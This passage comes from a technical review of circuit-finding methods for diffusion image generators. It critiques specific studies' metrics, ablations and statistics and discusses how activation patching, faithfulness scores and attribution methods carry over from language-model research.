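where $D$ is now the number of latent variables, $G$ is the number of input groups, $R_{:,d}$ lists the shares of variable $d$'s response that come from each group, and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal. A variable that responds to only one group scores 1, and one that responds equally to all groups scores 0. With four groups and shares of 50, 20, 20 and 10%, the score is 0.12.

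The measured averages were close to that, at 0.092 for tables and 0.125 for dSprites. Modularity was about 26% lower for tables, although the researchers report about 50% in their abstract. When they assigned inputs to groups at random, average modularity over all models fell only from 0.099 to 0.080. Most of the score therefore does not depend on meaningful groups, and even the image models hardly had separate circuits in this sense.

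### Copying whole layers cannot reveal a path

The activation experiments were supposed to identify the encoder pathways, but their design made this impossible. Each layer of the encoder in the 2026 study receives input only from the one before, so copying a complete layer from input A's run into input B's run makes every later layer compute exactly what it computed for A. The latent variables therefore come out the same whichever layer the experimenter copies.

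The researchers tried to isolate each layer's own contribution by subtraction:

$$\text{direct}(l)=\text{compound}(l)-\text{compound}(l+1),$$

where $\text{compound}(l)$ is the total change from copying layer $l$. In a chain, the two terms are equal until the last layer, so the earlier layers get a contribution of zero, however much they compute.

The freezing experiment has the same problem. It measures the share of an input's effect that disappears when a layer is frozen. Freezing any complete layer in a chain blocks the whole effect, so the measured shares were close to 100% for every layer and input group. Roy and colleagues recognise that both results follow from the chain structure, and recommend encoders with parallel routes for future work.

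Individual units are already connected by parallel routes, though. A researcher could take two dSprites images that differ only in shape, copy the activation of one encoder unit at a time from one image to the other, and record which latent variables change. Path patching could then test whether an early unit affects the "shape" variable through a particular later unit. Extending these paths through the decoder and ablating everything outside them would produce a circuit with a faithfulness score. The existing experiments show which latent variables affect the output, but not how the encoder computes them or how the decoder uses them.

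### A diffusion model with attention heads

Roy (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, studied a U-Net with 262 million parameters that generates faces 64 pixels wide. It has attention blocks on its 16×16 and 8×8 grids, each with eight heads. The data were 2,000 photographs from the CelebA dataset and 2,000 artificial faces that a program drew with controlled attributes such as glasses and hair colour.

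The original papers contradict Roy's reason for choosing this design, which was that the U-Nets in DDPM, an influential early diffusion model, and in Stable Diffusion have no explicit self-attention and so no heads to measure. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which introduced DDPM, describes self-attention on the 16×16 grid, one of the two grids where Roy uses it. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the work behind Stable Diffusion, lists a self-attention layer alongside cross-attention in each transformer block of the U-Net. *Diffusion Models Without Attention* (2023) reported knowing of no U-Net diffusion model that reached top performance without self-attention.

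The attention maps were also accessible. *Improving Sample Quality of Diffusion Models Using Self-Attention Guidance* (2022) shows maps from individual heads and layers of a standard diffusion U-Net. Roy could therefore have run the same analysis on a public model, where other researchers could check the results. Correcting this mistake also helps the study, because its findings may apply to standard models more directly than Roy expected.

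### Do photographs need more complex circuits?

Roy proposes that photographs of faces require more complex circuits than artificial ones. The complexity score for a layer multiplies three statistics of its activations:

$$C=\sigma\times r\times s,$$

where $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, $r$ is the distance between the smallest and the largest, and $s$ is their sparsity, a measure of how selectively the layer is active. None of these statistics describes a connection. Doubling every activation would quadruple the score, even if the next layer's normalisation cancelled the change.

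Across five training runs with different random seeds, the ratio of the CelebA score to the artificial-face score averaged 1.01, with a spread of 0.11 and a range of 0.82 to 1.15. Roy acknowledges that the difference isn't robust, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.90 to 1.10, but still concludes that the two kinds of image lead to different algorithms.

That conclusion rests partly on low p-values, some below 0.001. Testing many images can reliably show that one trained model has a higher score for photographs, but a model trained with another random seed may show the opposite. The effect sizes don't support the conclusion either. Roy reports a large effect of 0.80 for complexity, but the listed means of 0.114 and 0.116, with spreads of 0.007 and 0.008, give only about 0.27.

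### What attention entropy measures

Roy also reports eight functionally distinct attention heads, with roles such as edge detection, texture analysis, semantic integration and global structure. The main evidence is the entropy of each head's attention weights:

$$H(A_h)=-\sum A_{h,i,j}\log_2 A_{h,i,j}.$$

The entropy measures how widely the head spreads its attention for a single image position. It is 3 bits if the head attends equally to eight positions and 0 if it attends to only one.

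The entropy would be 3 bits whether the eight positions lay along the edge of a face, within a patch of hair or at random places in the background. It also doesn't depend on the values that the head copies from those positions. Two heads with identical attention weights could copy different information, one colour and the other orientation, so entropy can't show what a head computes.

Roy reports an entropy of 3.18 ± 0.12 for the edge head and 3.09 ± 0.18 for the texture head, though the abstract gives 4.16 for texture. The first two values are too close to distinguish the heads, so their names must depend on some other judgement, such as how the attention maps look.

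Roy also measured how much each head's activation varied at four stages of denoising. One head was most active early, when the image was mostly noise, and another in the middle. Roy treats this as further evidence of specialised roles, but the timing had almost no correlation with entropy (0.082, p = 0.846). Heads may well differ in when they are active, but that doesn't support the names Roy gave them.

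### Ablating layers instead of heads

The causal evidence comes from ablation. Roy removed the output of one group of layers at a time and measured the relative increase in the model's prediction error:

$$I=\frac{\text{error after ablation}-\text{normal error}}{\text{normal error}}.$$

Roy reports losses of 25.6% to 128.3% in the abstract. The detailed results, for artificial faces at step 300 of 1,000, range from 23.5% to 153.8%.

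| Layers removed | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| Early encoder | 23.5% |
| Middle encoder | 86.3% |
| Late encoder | 50.7% |
| Middle of the network | 153.8% |
| Early decoder | 37.3% |
| Middle decoder | 53.9% |
| Late decoder | 121.9% |

These results show that the model depends more on some groups of layers than on others, at least at this step. Roy suggests that the middle matters most because all information must pass through it, but the network's skip connections carry activations from the encoder to the decoder without passing through the middle. Removing a layer's entire output also creates off-distribution activations, which may account for some of the damage.

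None of the seven ablations isolates a head, and Roy acknowledges that testing the heads' roles would require ablating them individually. Roy also planned to disrupt specific pathways but reports no results for this. The study's measure of information flow compares the activations of neighbouring layers, which is correlational, so the study doesn't test any path between components.

A researcher could test the edge head by replacing its output with an average and checking whether errors increase more along edges than elsewhere, and more than when other heads' outputs are replaced in the same way. If so, path patching could remove the head's output from the input of one later block at a time to find which blocks use it. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of connection by feeding their relation head's output to the head that copies the shape.

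## Measuring a circuit's effect when the output is an image

A language model gives every next word a score. To study how it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", a researcher can subtract the score for "Rome" from the score for "Paris" and measure how ablating each component changes the difference. An image generator provides no such number. A 512 by 512 pixel colour picture contains 786,432 values, and countless pictures would be correct for the prompt "a street with a tree". Researchers therefore have to choose what to measure, and the same circuit can look nearly complete on one measure and poor on another.

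Take an invented circuit for drawing trees. From 100 random inputs, the full model draws a tree in 90 images, the ablated baseline in 10, and the circuit alone in 82. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{82-10}{90-10}=0.90.$$

Now suppose the researcher uses pixel error instead, which is the average difference from the image that the full model makes from the same input. The error falls from 0.20 for the ablated baseline to 0.15 for the circuit. The full model's error is zero, because it is being compared with itself, so the formula gives

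$$\frac{0.15-0.20}{0-0.20}=0.25.$$

Both scores are correct. The circuit usually draws a tree, but the tree's shape or the street around it differs from the full model's picture. The score of 0.90 is relevant to the claim that the circuit determines whether a tree appears. The claim that the circuit produces the picture fails, because the relevant score is 0.25.

Even the 0.90 may be misleading. The circuit could draw a tree in all 10 images where the full model draws none, but in only 72 of the 90 where the full model draws one. The total would still be 82, but the circuit and the model would agree on only 72 of the 100 images. Comparing them image by image would reveal this. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that averages can hide failures on individual inputs in language-model circuits too.

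### What each measure leaves out

**Pixel error** takes little compute and needs no second network, but it treats all pixels alike. If a fence has black and white bars one pixel wide, shifting it by one pixel makes every pixel of the fence wrong, though few people would notice. Changing a traffic light from red to green is a more important difference, but it may alter only one pixel in a thousand and so add little to the error.

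The error in a single denoising step is even less informative about the finished picture. When *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* replaced Qwen-Image's template tokens with averages, the model's first prediction changed by only 1.8%. Yet a few of the finished images showed a different object.

**Perceptual distances** such as LPIPS and DreamSim compare two images by the activations they produce in trained networks, which makes them less sensitive to small shifts. They measure how much an image changed, but not what changed. In the Qwen-Image pruning test, removing 216 attention heads gave an LPIPS distance of 0.21, yet the GenEval score barely fell. Removing 400 heads instead of 360 raised LPIPS only from 0.39 to 0.40, but lowered the preference score from 8.76 to 8.44.

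A perceptual distance works better as a limit on side effects. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, used DreamSim this way when they modified Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to produce attributes such as rain or a pencil-sketch style. A method can easily produce a pencil sketch by replacing the whole scene, so they compared methods at the same maximum average distance from the original images. With a limit of 0.3, their method succeeded in 41% of images and an established method, Concept Sliders, in 17%. With a limit of 0.5, the rates were 81% and 76%. Researchers could test an ablation that removes trees in the same way, and report its effect on trees alongside the change to everything else.

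**Segmented area**, the number of pixels that a segmentation model labels as tree, is closer to what most circuit claims are about. It also captures partial effects, such as a tree shrinking by half. But it can't distinguish four small trees from one large tree with the same total area, and the segmentation model may mislabel the distorted images that ablation often produces.

**Object classifiers** and similar programs give yes-or-no results, which depend heavily on the threshold. Wang and colleagues scored spatial relations with a lenient rule and a strict one. Adding "the" before both shapes in the prompt lowered the lenient score of their model with random embeddings by one percentage point, but lowered its strict score by 14 points (75.8% to 61.4%). The T5 model's strict score fell much further, from 74.9% to 30.9%. The random-embedding model is therefore more robust than the T5 model,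 but less robust than its lenient score suggests.

A yes-or-no answer can also miss a component that produces only part of the effect. If the generator needs two units to draw a recognisable tree, restoring one may produce a faint trunk that the classifier still doesn't label as a tree, so the unit appears to have no effect. The classifier's confidence would be a better measure here.

Measuring the effect of some interventions requires more than two outcome categories. Using prompts that contained a baseball bat, Mazur and colleagues suppressed two groups of features in FLUX Schnell, one active on the words "baseball bat" and the other on related words such as "glove". Suppressing the first group replaced or removed the object in 45.8% of images. Suppressing the second did so in only 6.3%, but in 87.5% it left an object with the right shape that was no longer recognisable as a baseball bat.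 A baseball bat detector might count both results as a missing bat. Mazur and colleagues could distinguish them because people labelled the images from a fixed list of outcomes, without knowing which intervention had produced each image.

*Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) studies prompts where one concept crowds out another, and sorts images into "mitigated", "unchanged" and "others". In Stable Diffusion 1.4, ablating more heads at once rarely fixed the problem and mostly moved images from "unchanged" to "others". A score that only recorded whether the original problem was gone could have counted some of those images as successes.

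**FID** compares two sets of images rather than two individual images. With $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the means and covariances of a classifier's features in each set, it is

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

Fréchet inception distance (FID) takes thousands of images to estimate reliably, so it can't score a single patched image. It also ignores the prompts. If an ablation made the model draw dogs for every cat prompt and cats for an equal number of dog prompts, FID might not change. FID is mainly useful for checking that an intervention hasn't damaged image quality. A GAN's discriminator can score single images, but the same image can get a different score at different points in training.

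**Human preference** depends on an image's realism, its attractiveness and often how well it matches the prompt, so a fall in preference doesn't show whether the tree circuit has failed. Asking people a specific question is more useful. In five of the experiments by Mazur and colleagues, three annotators labelled each image, and their pairwise agreement was 0.71 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

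### Turning a picture back into a word score

Yamamoto and colleagues found a way to get a single number from an image generator, like the one language models provide. They trained a language model with eight billion parameters to take Stable Diffusion's activations at one denoising step and answer questions about the finished image. A small convolutional network compresses the activations into 64 vectors, which take the place of 64 tokens in the language model's input. The training data contained about 2.5 million question-answer pairs drawn from 500,000 generated images.

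To find the components that control a door's colour, the researchers generate a red door and a blue door from the same noise. They then compute

$$M=\log p(\text{"red"}\mid H)-\log p(\text{"blue"}\mid H),$$

where $H$ contains the activations at one layer and step, and $p$ is the probability that the language model gives each answer (averaged per token for longer answers). They estimate each component's contribution to $M$ by multiplying the difference in its output between the two runs by the gradient of $M$. This is attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching that avoids a separate run for every component.

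The language model could respond to activations that have no effect on the picture, so the researchers also tested the components on finished images. They selected the components that scored highest, out of 1,375, at step 6 of 28 and replaced their outputs at every step with the outputs from the other run. A vision-language model then judged whether the attribute had changed. The table shows how often it had, averaged over five attributes.

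| Components chosen by | 4 swapped | 8 swapped | 16 swapped | 32 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 7.5% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| A vision-language model that reads the decoded image | 32.5% | 38.8% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| The language model that reads activations | 56.2% | 65.0% | 81.2% | 86.3% |

This is good causal evidence that the chosen components affect the attribute. It doesn't show how the components are connected, and the success rate doesn't measure how much the rest of the picture changed. Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the automatic judgements against human ones and that they tested only one diffusion model.

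### Choosing a replacement activation

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the original activation. Hadad and colleagues warn that zero can be an off-distribution activation, but in layers with ReLU it can be the normal state. For example, a curve detector that is active on 11% of image pieces outputs zero on the rest. This may help explain why replacing activations with zero worked better than replacing them with their average in their test on small photographs.

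Mean ablation can give a unit a less natural activation than zero ablation does. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on trees, which cover a tenth of the image, and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 1, so mean ablation sets it to 1 everywhere, adding a faint trace of tree even to the sky. Computing a separate average for each position avoids this but preserves the typical layout, with sky at the top and ground at the bottom. The ablated components would then still supply some of the layout information that the circuit is supposed to explain.

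In a diffusion model, the average should also come from the same denoising step, because activations change as the noise decreases. When Mazur and colleagues trained text-stream transcoders without information about the step, the transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

Replacing tokens with an average can give misleading results even when the average is computed carefully. When the template tokens were averaged, Qwen-Image sometimes drew its default portrait. If the experimenter measured only how often people appeared, the template tokens would seem to suppress people. The ablation probably weakened the signal for the requested object, so the model drew its default instead.

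Activations copied from another image have values that occur naturally, but perhaps not alongside the network's other activations. If one image has a tree on the left and another has a house there, copying the tree unit's map into the second image combines tree and house activations at the same positions. The result may reveal more about how the model handles this conflict than about how it draws trees.

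Fixed inserted values, like the averages that Bau and colleagues used to add doors to churches, have a similar problem. If half of all doors activate only unit A, at 10, and the other half activate only unit B, at 10, the averages are 5 and 5, which match no real door. A result that holds for several kinds of replacement is therefore more convincing than one that depends on a single kind.

### Matching two pictures

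The difficulty of making controlled pairs of photographs also affects other methods, such as causal scrubbing, which swaps activations between inputs that a proposed explanation treats as equivalent. In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda proposed applying causal scrubbing to the curve circuit, but expected this difficulty to require significant conceptual work.

Even when a generator starts both runs from the same noise, the positions in the two pictures may not match. A red door and a blue door will often have the same outline, so each position has a clear counterpart, but a dog and a bird usually won't. Copying activations from the position of the bird's wing into the dog's run may therefore change a part of the dog picture that was only background.

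One solution is to match image tokens by content instead of position, as Wang and colleagues did by grouping tokens according to the object they covered. Mazur and colleagues add up each feature's contributions over all positions. This reduces a typical graph from about 10,000 nodes to about 1,000. But opposite effects can cancel out, so a feature that contributes +3 to a target from one position and −3 from another appears to contribute nothing.

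### Unrolling the denoising steps

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, studied a Google DeepMind model that generates text by denoising, and treated all of its denoising steps as one large graph. The same approach works for images. For a sampler that adds no new noise along the way, one step can be written as

$$x_{k+1}=a_kx_k+b_k\,\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k,c),$$

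where $x_k$ is the partly denoised image at step $k$, $c$ is the prompt, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are fixed numbers. The unrolled graph has one copy of the network per step. The copies share their weights and the prompt, but in a standard model, a signal can pass from one step to the next only through the partly denoised image.

A small change $\delta_k$ in that image becomes

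$$\delta_{k+1}\approx(a_kI+b_kJ_k)\,\delta_k,$$

where $I$ leaves the change as it is and the matrix $J_k$ describes how each predicted value responds to each input value. Over 27 further steps, 27 such matrices act on the change. If each one enlarged it by 10%, it would grow 13-fold. If each one shrank it by 10%, only 6% would remain. In practice, a change can grow in some respects and shrink in others, so an early intervention may change the subject of the picture or leave no trace. The same repeated multiplication can make gradients unstable, which is why Yamamoto and colleagues read activations at the step of interest instead of working back from the finished image.

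An early ablation also changes the input to every later component. If ablating a head in the first step removes a dog from the picture, units that draw fur in step 20 will be inactive, even if they receive nothing directly from that head. To test one path between the two steps, an experimenter could give the altered image to one later component and the normal image to all the others. Engels and colleagues list activation patching across denoising steps as an open problem for their text model.

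Limiting what passes between steps made the connections between them easier to study. DiffusionGemma passes on its current tokens along with vectors that people can't read directly. Restricting each vector to the eight most likely tokens did not lower performance on benchmarks. If these tokens count as readable, the longest chain of unreadable computation falls from 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model to 1.1 times.

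Partly denoised images are harder to read. Yamamoto and colleagues asked about details that the prompt hadn't specified, such as the colour of a letter. Their language model answered these questions from activations better than a larger vision-language model did from the decoded image, especially at step 6. Since the details weren't in the prompt, the noisy image must have carried information about them that was hard to see. The comparison somewhat favours their own model, though, because they had trained it for this task and apparently used the vision-language model without further training.

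A model can also use something during generation that is missing from the finished output. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to compute the following numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold". An image model could also rely on a rough shape that later steps replace, and no measure of the finished picture would detect that shape.

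### Averaging, separating or skipping steps

Few researchers analyse the complete unrolled graph. One shortcut is to average over steps, as Wang and colleagues did with attention maps. This works well for a head with a steady role, but a head with an effect of 0.6 in the first five of 50 steps and none afterwards has the same average as one with a constant effect of 0.06.

Ablating a component at every step also leaves it unclear when that component matters. *Dominant vs. Dominated* repeated its head ablations in only about the first fifth of the steps. The pattern was much the same as with ablation at every step, so most of the effect of ablating throughout may come from the early steps.

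Analysing each step separately preserves these differences but takes longer. Mazur and colleagues needed about 40 minutes on a high-end H100 chip for each graph. At that rate, their comparison of 20 features over four steps would take about 53 hours, and the same study of a 50-step model would take about four weeks.

The scores from different steps may not be comparable either. Roy measured the relative increase in prediction error after an ablation, which depends on the size of the original error. Removing the middle layers at noise level 300 of 1,000 raised the error from 0.0246 to 0.0624, or by 154%. Roy's accuracy figures imply that the error without ablation is about 0.12 at level 100 and 0.003 at level 900. The same absolute increase would therefore be 31% at level 100 and more than 1,200% at level 900.

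Separate graphs also leave out the connections between steps. In FLUX Schnell's last step, text sources supply only 5% of the contributions, but most of the rest come from the picture, which earlier steps made using the text. The 5% therefore covers only the text's direct influence in that step.

Running a single step, as in the Qwen-Image experiments on template tokens, avoids these problems, because no later step can spread or repair a change. But the results apply only to that step's noise level, which may not be typical. Wu and Summa found that attention in Stable Diffusion 3 is most concentrated on a few tokens in the early steps and less so later. A study of attention sinks that runs only the first step may therefore overestimate how strong they are in later steps.

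### Do circuits change with the noise level?

In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda also asked whether different circuits are active at different noise levels. Later research shows that the important components change during denoising, but it hasn't shown that one complete circuit replaces another.

Yamamoto and colleagues scored components at steps 6, 13 and 21. Feed-forward layers in the earliest blocks, especially the first, ranked high at all three steps and for every attribute shown. Attention heads contributed less through text tokens at later steps, while the four highest-scoring components accounted for a growing share of the total. Mazur and colleagues found a similar shift in FLUX Schnell, where connections between the text and image streams fell from 14.9% of all edges in the first step to 2.0% in the last. By then, most edges from the image stream started in layers 0 and 1 or layers 4 to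 7.

Different properties of the picture also become readable at different steps. The language model could already use the activations at step 6 to answer many questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint. Its answers about colour and material improved mostly between steps 6 and 13, and its answers about the number of objects improved mostly between steps 13 and 21. A wrong answer at an early step doesn't prove that the information was missing, since the language model may have failed to extract it.

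Interventions provide stronger evidence. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) measures how late in denoising a concept can still be inserted by finding where the success rate crosses 70% and 50%. If these points are close together, a small difference in timing has a large effect on success. Tinaz and colleagues could change layout only early in denoising, but they could change style in the middle. Mazur and colleagues could remove a cat only by suppressing its text features in the first two steps.

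These results don't necessarily mean that a component changes its function. The text features for "cat" may have the same direct effect at every step, but suppressing them no longer removes the cat once the picture contains one. To show a change of function, a researcher would have to find that the component's output is different at low noise, or that other components respond to it differently.

Different graphs at different steps don't by themselves show that the circuits are separate, because Bayat Makou and colleagues compared language-model circuits that had different edges but performed the same function. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also ran them on small transformers trained to follow two rules with different groups of components.

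A similar test would work for denoising. A researcher could find one circuit at step 6 and another at step 21, then run each alone at both steps. If both circuits worked equally well at both steps, the differences between their graphs would not matter much for the behaviour. If each worked only at its own step, the answer to Nanda's question would be yes.

### What carries over from transformer research

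Many of the methods come from research on transformers, especially language models. The table shows how far each applies to image generators.

| Method | Transfers unchanged | Needs a new measure or choice | No counterpart yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copying an activation from one run to another | A score for the picture, matching positions, and the steps to patch | An established way to patch between denoising steps |
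| Mean ablation | Replacing an activation with its average | Separate averages for each step, and possibly for each position | – |
| Path patching | Sending a changed signal to only one later component | A score for that component's effect on the picture | A tested path that spans several denoising steps |
| Faithfulness | The formula | The behaviour to measure, with a separate check on the rest of the picture | A score for a complete circuit in a large text-to-image model |
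| Attribution patching | Multiplying a gradient by the change in a component's output | A score with usable gradients, such as the word score of Yamamoto and colleagues | Reliable gradients from the finished image back through dozens of steps |
| Sparse autoencoders and transcoders | Describing activations with a few features | Training that takes the noise level into account | A causal graph of features across denoising steps |
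| Feature graphs | Adding up the contributions to one feature | A way to combine positions without hiding opposite effects | A graph that explains a whole image |
| Testing circuits across conditions | Running a circuit found in one condition in another | Noise levels as the conditions | A test of whether circuits from different denoising steps are interchangeable |
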